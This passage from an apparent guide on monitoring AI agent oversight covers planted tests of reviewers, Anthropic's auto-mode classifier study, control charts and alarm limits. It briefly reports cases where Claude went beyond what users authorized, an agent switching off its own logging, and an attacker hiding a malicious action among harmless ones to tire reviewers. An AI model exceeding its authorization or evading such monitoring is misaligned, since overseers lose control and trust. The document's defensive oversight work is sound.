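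Ten tests would be too few, because eight refusals out of ten would be consistent with a catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%, and four out of ten with 17% to 69%. Smaller declines take more tests to detect. The firm would need about 300 in each of the two months to detect a drop from 80% to 70% with reasonable confidence. At 15 seconds each, 100 tests would take reviewers only 25 minutes in total.

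The firm can then estimate how many dangerous real requests its reviewers approved. If it finds that 60 of the real requests they refused were dangerous, and they caught 40% of the dangerous requests in the tests, there were probably about 150 dangerous real requests, of which reviewers approved 90. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number approved could be anywhere from 60 to about 130.

This estimate assumes that planted tests are as hard to spot as real dangers, and difficulty greatly affects the catch rate. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another. If the firm switched to easier tests, its catch rate could rise even if its reviewers had become less attentive. The firm should keep the same mix of difficulty and type each month and report results for each type separately. It also needs many different tests,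 because a hundred results from five repeated commands are much weaker evidence than a hundred from distinct ones.

The timing of tests matters too. In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. But if spotting one problem makes reviewers briefly more careful, clustered tests will overstate the catch rate. The firm should space tests at random, including late in a shift.

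The tests should also include a few harmless requests that look alarming. Reviewers who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate, and the firm would find out only if it also measured *f*. The firm should keep test results out of the ordinary rejection rate. In the slacker-reviewers case, including the 100 tests would raise that rate from 3% to about 4%, which someone might mistake for an improvement.

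Reviewers should know that the firm tests them, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results to judge people's performance. They suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic reported the largest published planted test of people who approve agent actions when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did nothing.

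The testers refused the planted command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached the later prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference.

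Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused only 6 that it allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, a smaller gain than a firm might expect from a second check.

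Several features of the study make it hard to apply the 13.6% elsewhere. The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Each saw a single planted danger among many ordinary prompts, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who regularly see dangerous requests. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its announcement presented the results as a reason to rely on that product.

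The comparison covers only catch rates, and a classifier can raise its catch rate by blocking more of everything. Anthropic's separate figures suggest that this isn't the main explanation, but they also come from the company. Still, 13.6% is low enough that a firm shouldn't assume its reviewers do well without testing them. The invented firm's 80% might be far too high.

### How airports test screeners

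Airports have used planted tests on a much larger scale. Threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it, in case the test distracted from a real weapon. Similarly, if a test replaced or altered a real request from an agent, the review screen would need to show the reviewer the original request afterwards.

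In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied how many of these tests it takes to compare screeners fairly. They analysed about 1.2 million tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for comparing groups or as a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average, if the result could send someone for retraining.

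These numbers limit what a smaller organization can conclude about individual reviewers. If the invented firm has ten reviewers and runs 100 tests a month, each reviewer sees about ten. The firm can judge the team's catch rate every month, but it would need ten months to collect 100 tests for one person. A manager who reprimanded someone for missing three out of ten would mostly be responding to chance.

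The tests also became less informative over time. In the first half-year, 93 tests were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth it took 189. The average score had risen toward 90% or beyond, so good screeners could not score much higher than the rest. Screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell from the data which explanation was right. They recommend replacing more images, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%. A firm whose catch rate climbs should likewise try some new tests before concluding that its reviewers have improved.

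To check whether the scores reflected real ability, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. However, screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items. Earlier research had found that about a third of projected images at one airport looked unrealistic, and some screeners recognize them as artificial. The scores are therefore a better guide to who is performing well, or whether performance is changing, than to how many real weapons get through.

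Covert tests also check more than the X-ray screen, since an officer might find the item by hand. A firm could run a similar test a few times a year by having an agent attempt a dangerous action in an isolated copy of its systems. The request would pass through the guardrail, the review screen and the reviewer as usual, and the firm could see which of them stopped it.

Adding a second reviewer is another way, besides planted tests, to catch more of the rare dangers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. A second reviewer may be worth the extra effort for the few agent actions that could be catastrophic.

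### Testing automated reviewers

When a classifier approves actions in a person's place, the number of actions it blocks doesn't show what share of dangerous actions it catches or what share of safe ones it wrongly blocks. Anthropic reported earlier that auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. Suppose a classifier with those rates checks 200,000 actions in a month, of which 20 are dangerous. It would block about 17 dangerous actions and 800 harmless ones. If it stopped catching dangerous actions entirely, the total would fall only from about 817 to 800, which would be easy to miss on a chart.

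Because the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's figures also show a trade-off between missed cases and wrong blocks. The classifier's fast first filter missed only 6.6% of those cases but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the filter flags, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A firm comparing two classifiers therefore needs both error rates for each.

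Results also depend heavily on what the tests contain. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate. In most of the misses Anthropic reviewed, its classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't thereby agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A firm should include such cases in its planted tests, because obviously destructive commands alone wouldn't reveal this weakness.

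Automated reviewers are much easier to test than people. A firm can run thousands of stored requests through a classifier overnight, without the fatigue or resentment that so much testing would cause in people. But a classifier's mistakes may be more systematic. If it misses one kind of dangerous action, it may do so every time, for every team that uses it, whereas a person might catch the same action on another occasion. The firm should therefore look at which types of test the classifier fails as well as how many.

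It should also repeat the whole set whenever the vendor changes the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic dangerous actions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old one had caught. The update was an improvement overall, but a firm mainly worried about attacks in that 2% would have become less safe, and would have found out only by rerunning its old tests.

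## Setting baselines and alarm limits

Rejection rates, override counts and catch rates vary from month to month even when nothing has changed, so a firm has to decide in advance how large a change should prompt an investigation. Waiting for incidents instead would take far too long.

### Why incident counts warn too late

Even a year without a serious incident is weak evidence that a firm's controls haven't loosened. If its agents cause a serious incident once every two years on average, and incidents occur independently, the chance of a clean year is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If the rate doubles to one a year, the chance is still e^(−1), or 37%. A year with at least one incident is also weak evidence that controls have loosened, since doubling the rate raises the probability of such a year only from 39% to 63%.

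The firm could wait for stronger evidence, such as three incidents in one year. At the original risk, this would cause a false alarm in only 1.4% of years. At the doubled risk, it would happen in 8% of years, so the firm would wait about 12 years on average for the alarm, with about one serious incident a year in the meantime.

Less serious events are more frequent, but their rates can also be mostly noise. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined the recordable injury rate, the measure that misled BP at Texas City. This rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Ten construction companies supplied monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours over 15 years. For each company, the researchers fitted several statistical models to the injury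 rate, kept the best one, and tested it repeatedly on data held back from the fitting. They also used simulations to estimate how much of the result was due to chance.

One study concluded that the injury rate was 96% to 98% random, meaning that the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. Past rates predicted future rates reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. Changes in the injury rate had no detectable association with deaths.

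"Random" is too strong a word, because a real cause that the models left out, such as a new site manager, would also have made the rate unpredictable. The reported dataset size of 3.26 trillion hours is also implausible, because ten companies would have needed more than 100 million full-time workers to accumulate it in 15 years. If the intended figure was 3.26 billion hours, they would have needed about 109,000 workers, which is believable.

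The problem with small counts doesn't depend on that dataset, though. If a company has one injury in 200,000 hours, Hallowell and colleagues calculate that its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. Two injuries in the next 200,000 hours would double the reported rate but wouldn't be evidence that anything had changed.

A firm that needed 100 months of incident data would wait more than eight years and probably replace its agents' model many times before then. Hallowell and colleagues recommend frequent measurements of the safety system itself. The invented firm's reviewers refused 120 requests in month 1, enough to calculate a rate, as Hopkins's rule requires.

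### Control charts for proportions

Comparing month 1 with month 6, as the invented firm's tables do, leaves out the months in between and how much the indicator varied. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide for health service staff, criticizes such comparisons and recommends control charts. A control chart plots an indicator over time, with a center line at the baseline and a limit on each side. A point between the limits is consistent with chance, while a point outside them suggests that something has changed.

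For a proportion, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the limits as:

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the baseline proportion and *n* is the number of cases behind each point. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation. With a baseline rejection rate of 6% and 2,000 reviews a month, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points and the limits are about 4.4% and 7.6%. A month with 89 to 151 rejections would fall inside them.

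If nothing has changed, a chart with limits at three standard errors gives a false alarm about once in 370 points. With limits at two standard errors, it gives one about once in 22. NHS England and NHS Improvement advise against the narrower limits because staff would waste time reacting to noise.

The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to refuse each request, independently of the others. But one confused agent might send 30 bad requests in an afternoon, so the refusal rate can vary more than the formula allows and cross the limits too often. An XmR chart avoids this assumption by setting its limits from the typical change between consecutive points. This is better than using the standard deviation of the whole series, because a steady decline increases that standard deviation and widens the limits that should catch it.

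An XmR chart needs at least 20 points, according to NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts*. The firm could collect them in 20 weeks instead of 20 months by plotting weekly figures, but these would vary more. With 500 reviews a week, the limits from the formula would widen to 2.8% and 9.2%.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Many dashboards compare the latest month with the average of the previous few. This is a poor way to detect drift, even though recent months resemble the present most closely. Suppose the firm's rejection rate has been steady at 6% and then falls by half a percentage point a month, with 2,000 reviews every month and no noise.

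| Month of the decline | Rejection rate | Lower limit, baseline fixed at 6% | Average of previous three months | Lower limit, moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 4.4% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 4.4% (alarm) | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 1.1% (alarm) |

The fixed baseline triggers an alarm in month 4. The moving baseline doesn't trigger one until month 10, when reviewers refuse only 1% of requests. Each fall in the rate lowers the moving baseline, much as NASA came to accept O-ring erosion as normal. From month 3 onward, the rate is exactly one point below the average of the previous three months. That gap is too small to cross the limit until month 10, and it crosses then only because the standard error shrinks as the rate approaches zero.

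Noise would often trigger the moving-baseline alarm earlier, with roughly a one-in-five chance in each of months 3 to 5. If the rate fell more slowly, by a quarter of a point a month, the chance would be only about one in 25 in the early months. Without noise, that slower decline would trigger the fixed-baseline alarm in month 7 and the moving-baseline alarm in month 24, when reviewers would be refusing nothing.

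### Charts for slow trends

Even with a fixed baseline, an ordinary control chart is slow to detect small changes because it tests each month separately. Four months slightly below the baseline may each be unremarkable but together be good evidence of a decline.

A cumulative-sum chart adds up these small shortfalls. Each month the firm subtracts the rejection rate from the 6% baseline, subtracts a small allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the firm sets it to zero so that months of high rejection rates don't offset later shortfalls. The chart signals an alarm when the total passes a limit. A common choice is an allowance of half a standard error and a limit of five standard errors, which here are 0.27 and 2.66 percentage points. A second total, which subtracts the baseline from the rejection rate instead, would detect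 a rise.

An exponentially weighted chart plots a smoothed version of the rate instead. With a weight of 0.2, the invented firm adds 20% of this month's rate to 80% of last month's smoothed value, so older months count for less and less. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a formula for the limits. The firm's lower limit settles at about 5.5%.

The table applies both methods to a decline of a quarter of a point a month, again ignoring noise.

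| Month of the decline | Rejection rate | Shortfall from 6% | Running total | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75% | 0.25 | 0 | 5.95% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 5.86% |
| 3 | 5.25% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 5.74% |
| 4 | 5.00% | 1.00 | 1.44 | 5.59% |
| 5 | 4.75% | 1.25 | 2.42 | 5.42% (alarm) |
| 6 | 4.50% | 1.50 | 3.65 (alarm) | 5.24% |

In month 3, for example, the shortfall is 0.75. Subtracting the allowance of 0.27 leaves 0.48, which is added to the previous total of 0.23. The ordinary chart would trigger its alarm in month 7, only a month or two after the cumulative-sum chart. The gap grows as the drift slows. If the drift were a tenth of a point a month, the cumulative-sum chart would trigger its alarm in month 10 and the ordinary chart in month 16.

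In the textbook chapter's comparison, an ordinary chart of individual measurements takes 44 points on average to detect a sudden, lasting shift of one standard deviation, and a cumulative-sum chart takes about 10. The cumulative-sum chart also gives fewer false alarms, about one in 465 points. But the ordinary chart is slightly faster for large jumps, so people often run both. A firm could instead use one exponentially weighted chart with a weight of 0.4, which detects large jumps almost as quickly and the one-standard-deviation shift in about 13 points.

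After fixing a problem, a firm can learn sooner whether the fix worked by starting the running total at half the limit instead of zero. In the chapter's example, this cuts the average time to detect the small shift from about 10 points to 6, and false alarms become only slightly more common.

### When to set a new baseline

One month is too short for a reliable baseline. With 2,000 reviews, an observed rate of 6% is consistent with a true rate from 5.0% to 7.1%, and any error in the baseline would affect the firm's comparisons with every later month. Six months would narrow the range to 5.6% to 6.4%. NHS Education for Scotland advises teams to freeze the baseline and extend it forward, but only if the baseline period contains no sign of an unusual change.

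A stable baseline may still be unacceptable. In one of the NHS guide's examples, a hospital's complaints show only ordinary variation, yet the hospital can expect up to 120 a month. Similarly, if reviewers catch 14% of planted tests every month, the chart will never trigger an alarm. The firm therefore also needs a minimum catch rate based on how many dangerous approvals it can tolerate, regardless of its past performance.

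A firm that never updates its baseline can miss a decline that follows an improvement. NHS England and NHS Improvement illustrate this with dice. They rolled an ordinary die 15 times, then 12 more times, adding 20 to each result to represent a better treatment. For the last three points, they rolled a die marked 4, 5 and 6 and added only 10, to represent a partial relapse. On a chart with the original limits, the relapse still looks like a great improvement. But updating the limits too early can cause false alarms. An imagined analyst who recalculated them after only four of the improved results got limits so narrow that three ordinary rolls triggered alarms.

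The guide recommends setting new limits only when the change is statistically significant, staff can identify a real cause, and the change has lasted. Drift could meet all three conditions, although they are sensible for a hospital improving its care. For example, a team under deadline pressure might stop reading long scripts, causing a significant and lasting fall in the rejection rate. A firm should therefore keep the old baseline until it also has evidence that the new level is safe.

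A new model or a changed vendor default is often a good reason to set a new baseline, because the old figures may no longer be comparable. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, would require an institution to suspend an agent when its underlying model changes, discard the old baseline and recent data, and reinstate the agent only after it passes new tests and has a new baseline. The proposal allows no waivers for the two riskier of its three tiers. A less strict firm should at least log each new baseline, with the old and new levels, as it would log a guardrail change.

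Frequent resets can turn a fixed baseline into a moving one. Suppose the firm's rejection rate falls by a quarter of a point a month, and the firm resets the baseline to the current rate with every quarterly model release. The ordinary chart would again trigger no alarm until month 24. To prevent this, the firm can keep the original baseline on the chart beside the new one. It should also keep the baseline for planted tests unchanged, because those tests measure the reviewers, and a new agent model is no reason to expect less of them.

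### Denominators, teams and stakes

The choice of denominator affects both the measured size of a change and the width of the limits. At the invented firm, the share of reviewed requests that reviewers refused halved, from 6% in month 1 to 3% in month 6. Refusals per 1,000 agent actions fell by more than 60%, from 1.2 to 0.45, because the firm also sent a smaller share of actions to review. The first measure is more useful for studying what happens in review, and the second for tracking how many of all agent actions review stops.

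The limits also have to change with the number of reviews. The firm had 3,000 reviews in month 6, so the limits narrow to 4.7% and 7.3%. The 3% rate is far below the lower limit, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the fall.

A chart for the whole firm can hide a serious problem in one team. If ten teams each have 200 reviews a month and one stops refusing anything, the firm's refusal rate falls only from 6% to 5.4%, well inside the chart's limits. But separate charts for each team are much less sensitive. Their limits are about 1% and 11%, so a team's refusal rate could fall by more than three quarters without an alarm. Cumulative-sum charts or quarterly figures would help detect smaller changes.

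High-stakes requests should have their own chart for the same reason, but there may be too few of them for it to work. With 100 reviews a month and a 6% baseline refusal rate, the lower limit is below zero, so the chart can't trigger an alarm even if reviewers refuse nothing. The limit rises above zero only when each point covers more than 141 reviews. If there are fewer, the firm should combine months or plant more high-stakes tests.

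Splitting also multiplies false alarms. Suppose the firm watches 15 indicators for each of ten teams, giving 150 charts. With limits at three standard errors, it can expect about five false alarms a year if the charts vary independently. With limits at two, it would get about seven a month, and people would soon ignore them. Widening the limits to 3.5 standard errors would reduce false alarms to less than one a year, but the average wait to detect a shift of one standard error would rise from 44 months to about 160. It might be better to use some of the charts only to investigate alarms from a handful of main indicators.

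### Two-level alarms

Sensitive alarms are easier to tolerate if the first response takes little effort. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a firm with a single limit must use it to decide both whether a person should look at an agent and whether to take the agent offline. They propose a separate limit for each decision.

One method monitors an agent's stated reasoning, not the organization's permissions. Software converts the text of each run into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages these lists over approved runs to set a baseline, then measures how far the average of the latest 100 runs is from that baseline. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a person reads a sample of recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. The system quarantines the agent if the distance exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or if the first alarm stays unresolved for too long (2 days for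 the riskiest agents, 14 for the least risky). Other agents that depend on the quarantined one have to stop too.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested this in a simulation with 17 synthetic agents and artificial data, without running any language models. The ten agents whose data hadn't drifted stayed below the threshold. The seven with artificial drift all exceeded it by factors of 3.3 to 8.3, so the system quarantined them at once. No agent triggered the first level, so the simulation didn't test the part of the proposal that matters most for gradual drift.

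The study revealed a mistake that firms could easily make with other indicators. For the riskiest agents, the researchers compared 500 approved runs with only 100 recent ones. They set the threshold by splitting the 500 into halves, which ignored the extra noise in a sample of only 100. As a result, about 90% of the riskiest agents whose data hadn't drifted triggered an alarm, instead of the intended 5%. Matching the sample sizes fixed this, but the researchers caution that real data may vary more than their method assumes.

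The two levels could work for organizational drift as well. For the invented firm, with a steady volume of agent actions, they might look like this:

| Indicator | Baseline | Look into it | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on 100 planted tests a month | 80% | Below 68% | Below 60%, the firm's minimum |
| Rejection rate on 2,000 reviews a month | 6% | Outside 4.4% to 7.6%, or a cumulative-sum alarm | Not on this indicator alone |
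| Irreversible actions that no person reviewed | 100 a month | Above 130 | Above 200 |
| An agent switches off its own logging | Never | Once | Once |

The first-level limits for the catch rate and irreversible actions are three standard errors from the baseline, while their second-level limits depend on how much harm the firm can accept. The rejection rate has no second level because a fall may be a good sign.

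Managers should agree in advance on who responds to a first-level alarm, how, and by what deadline. The deadline would stop them from leaving an alarm open indefinitely, but if the firm has too few people to investigate, a deadline as short as two days could turn many false alarms into shutdowns.

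## Acting on an alarm and keeping the figures honest

When an alarm goes off, someone has to find out what changed and decide what the agents may do from then on. The people who understand the change best are often the ones who wanted it, so the firm should settle beforehand who will decide and how.

### From alarm to decision

The invented firm's baseline is 100 irreversible actions a month that no person reviewed. It investigates at 130 and restricts its agents at 200, so a monthly count of 160 would lead to an investigation but not to restrictions.

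Someone should first check that the increase is real. A software update may have started logging each retry as a separate action, or a team whose logs were missing may have begun sending them. Here, 15 of the 160 are duplicates, and the remaining 145 are still over the limit.

The next step is to sort the actions by the rule that allowed them. Sixty ran under a single allow-rule, which a customer-support team wrote so that its agent could email refund confirmations without asking. Without those emails, the count would be 85. Someone reads all 60 emails and finds no mistakes.

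Refund emails are easy to judge, but people can disagree about riskier actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. If a cautious reader takes over from a pragmatic one, the agents will seem to have become more dangerous. The firm can avoid this by giving one reader a mixture of old and recent cases with the dates removed.

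The firm then has to decide whether the change was justified, using the same questions about evidence, authority and reversibility that it asks about any wider permission. The support team's leader wrote the rule because the queue was long. He hadn't tested it or asked the manager responsible for refunds, so the change counts as drift even though all 60 emails were fine.

Finally, the firm restores the old limit or approves the new one. Sixty correct emails are evidence for the new limit, but they are consistent with an error rate as high as 5%. If the refunds manager can accept one wrong email in 100, she needs about 300 correct ones in a row. The agent should go back to asking for approval, and at 60 emails a month, reaching 300 will take four more months. She could get some of the evidence sooner by running the agent on old refund cases without sending anything. If the results are good,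 she can approve the new limit with an expiry date.

The quicker option, raising the limit to 170 because 160 did no harm, would repeat the reasoning that led NASA and Thiokol to accept O-ring erosion. When a count passes the second limit, the firm should restore the old restrictions before investigating. It should also restore them if nobody has made a decision by the deadline.

### Fixing thresholds and responses in advance

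A firm that waits for an alarm before deciding how to respond will probably decide under pressure. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) advise developers of advanced AI models to set their thresholds before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

Their proposal, which borrows from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, pairs two kinds of measure. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works, such as how many times a month users trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. In each pair, if the risk indicator reaches one threshold, the control indicator must meet another.

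In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. This limit is the risk tolerance, the level of risk the company commits not to exceed. Choosing any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third.

The invented firm could use the number of dangerous requests its reviewers receive each month as the risk indicator and their catch rate as the control indicator. If it will tolerate at most 40 dangerous approvals a month, the lowest acceptable catch rate is 1 − 40/N, where N is the number of dangerous requests that month.

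| Dangerous requests a month | Lowest acceptable catch rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 400 | 90% |

The firm's fixed minimum catch rate of 60% is therefore adequate only while its agents make about 100 dangerous requests a month. At 200 requests, reviewers who catch 60% would approve 80 dangerous actions without triggering the restriction, and even their normal rate of 80% would leave no margin.

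Campos and colleagues say a developer that can't reach the required control threshold must pause development until it can. The firm's equivalent would be to stop granting permissions and take away tools, credentials or tasks until its agents make fewer dangerous requests. Withdrawing allow-rules alone wouldn't achieve this, because it would send more requests to the same reviewers.

Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to link a model's capabilities to the amount of harm it might cause. The firm's calculation is simpler, but it can only roughly estimate how many of its requests are dangerous, using refusals and planted tests. The table is still useful because it commits the firm to expecting more of its reviewers as the danger grows.

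### Who should own the indicators

Campos and colleagues separate three roles. A risk owner is the senior manager responsible for a particular risk. A chief risk officer runs the risk process and challenges the managers' decisions, but doesn't own any risks, because otherwise deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority over managing risk. Auditors outside both groups check the work, and internal auditors report to a board committee. Campos and colleagues warn that without such checks, risk management can quickly become "purely performative."

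At the invented firm, the head of engineering might own the risk, since her teams use the agents, but she shouldn't also be responsible for the indicators. Wider autonomy lets her teams deliver more, so she benefits from a chart that shows no drift and from a narrow definition of "irreversible". Someone in security or finance, whose targets don't depend on what the agents produce, could calculate the figures and raise the alarm.

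Mitchell and colleagues apply the same principle to reviewers. The person overseeing an agent shouldn't benefit when its work is approved, and the employer should remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The usual arrangement for coding agents doesn't meet this standard, because the developer who wants the task finished also approves the agent's commands.

Independence also has a drawback, because someone who gets none of the benefit of autonomy but some of the blame for an accident has a reason to object to everything. The firm could let the owner of the indicators restore an old limit for a few weeks and leave the permanent decision to a manager senior to both sides. A company of 20 people may have nobody that independent, but two teams could calculate each other's figures, or an outsider could recalculate one month's figures each year from the raw logs.

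### Why more reviews may backfire

An obvious response to an alarm is to send more actions to human reviewers. Turan built a simulation in which this can make things worse. A guardrail gives each of the 125 actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a single reviewer, who gradually tires. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after *n* reviews is:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

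*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% of dangers by the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. A lower threshold means that the guardrail lets fewer dangerous actions through unreviewed, but it also tires the reviewer sooner. The safest setting is somewhere in the middle:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are reviewed |
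|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and was not measured in people. A firm shouldn't adopt 64% or 72% as a target, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. Most actions agents take are harmless, and the invented firm sends only 1.5% of its agents' actions to a person.

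The simulated reviewer also never rests or hands work over to anyone. By Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 who reviews all 125 actions would miss about 36% of dangers spread evenly through the queue. Two fresh reviewers who split the queue would miss about 3%. The model therefore supports splitting the work among reviewers at least as much as sending them less.

The evidence from real people is mixed. Anthropic's testers did worse later in their sessions, but Ancker and colleagues found no detectable effect of clinicians' overall workload. Before adding reviews, a firm could compare its own catch rate on planted tests early and late in a shift.

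Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a guardrail that sends 88% of harmless actions to review, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guardrail sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire. Using a less sensitive guardrail helps only if it still sends the malicious action to review, and the benefit depends on the same assumption about fatigue.

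### Alternatives to more reviews

Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and suggest ways to get more from each review. Software can first check whatever doesn't need judgement. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that a reviewer sees how they fit, but this suits only work that staff can undo. For a high-stakes decision, an on-screen prompt can have the reviewer name the assumption behind the approval. Early evidence suggests that people like systems with this kind of friction less.

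Sandboxing needs no sustained attention from reviewers. An agent that tests code on a copy of a database can delete every table without harming customers. But the firm can't isolate an agent from customers if the agent's job is to write to them.

Expiry dates for permissions create work. If the invented firm gave all 120 of its agents' permissions a 90-day limit, it would have to decide 40 renewals each month, and a tired manager might approve them all. The firm could reduce the number by letting unused permissions lapse automatically. With 66 of the 120 unused in month 6, that would leave about 18 renewals a month.

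Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks, including doing some of the work without AI. Rotation should help most if reviewers miss dangers late in long sessions. If they miss a particular danger because they don't understand it, rotation would do little, and the firm should train them or give the review to someone who understands it.

### How people game indicators

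Most of the workforce at BP's Texas City refinery received a bonus that depended on the whole site's performance. As Hopkins recounts in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, cost-cutting determined 50% of the bonus, and safety, measured by recordable injuries, determined 10%. Senior managers had individual contracts in which health, safety and the environment together typically counted for less than 20%. None of the safety measures in those contracts covered the refining process.

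Hopkins thinks the safety weighting, though small, helped drive reported injuries to a very low level. He suggests that a bonus works partly as praise, and that praise can be powerful. If so, a firm could distort an indicator just by congratulating the teams with the best figures.

BP also counted spills but did not tie bonuses to them, and the spills got worse. Managers may ignore an indicator that has no consequences, but adding consequences gives people an incentive, in Hopkins's words, to "manage the indicator itself". Hopkins still supports linking pay to process safety, but urges extreme care before including counts of safety activity, which people can inflate in good faith, whereas understating equipment failures takes some dishonesty.

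Several of the indicators for agents would be easy to improve in the wrong way if a firm turned them into targets:

| Target | Easy way to meet it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Every review lasts at least 30 seconds | Pause before clicking "approve" | Review times cluster just above 30 seconds for short and long requests alike |
| Fewer exceptions | Turn exceptions into general rules | The number of actions that last year's rules would have forbidden doesn't fall |
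| A rejection rate of at least 6% | Refuse harmless requests, then approve them on the second try | Many refused requests get approval later without any change |
| A catch rate of at least 80% | Make the planted tests easier | The catch rate drops on new tests written by someone outside the team |
| Every alarm closed within a week | Close alarms without reading any cases | An independent reader can't find the evidence behind the decisions |

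People can do most of these without bad intentions. A reviewer who waits 30 seconds has done what her employer asked, and a manager may sincerely believe that an exception should become a rule. Hopkins advises organizations to investigate a poor activity figure before penalizing anyone, because staff may not have had the resources to do the work.

He also suggests giving each senior manager a goal they can influence. A personnel manager can't do much about gas leaks but can make sure safety-critical jobs are filled. At the invented firm, one manager's goal could be to keep the number of trained reviewers in line with the number of requests. Such goals needn't be numerical. In one company Hopkins studied, the chief executive set objectives for each of his direct reports and rated them on a four-point scale tied to their pay. This leaves managers less to manipulate, though it depends on the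 chief executive's judgement.

### Is timing reviewers surveillance?

Recording how long each person takes over each request is surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues concede about their own proposal. People who fear that a manager will use the times against them may also adjust how long they take, which would make the figures less reliable.

One response is to report results only for the team. Individual results from planted tests are mostly noise over a single month anyway. But a team figure can hide a reviewer who approves everything. If the firm's other nine reviewers each catch 80% of dangerous requests, the team's catch rate is still 72%, above the 68% at which the firm would investigate.

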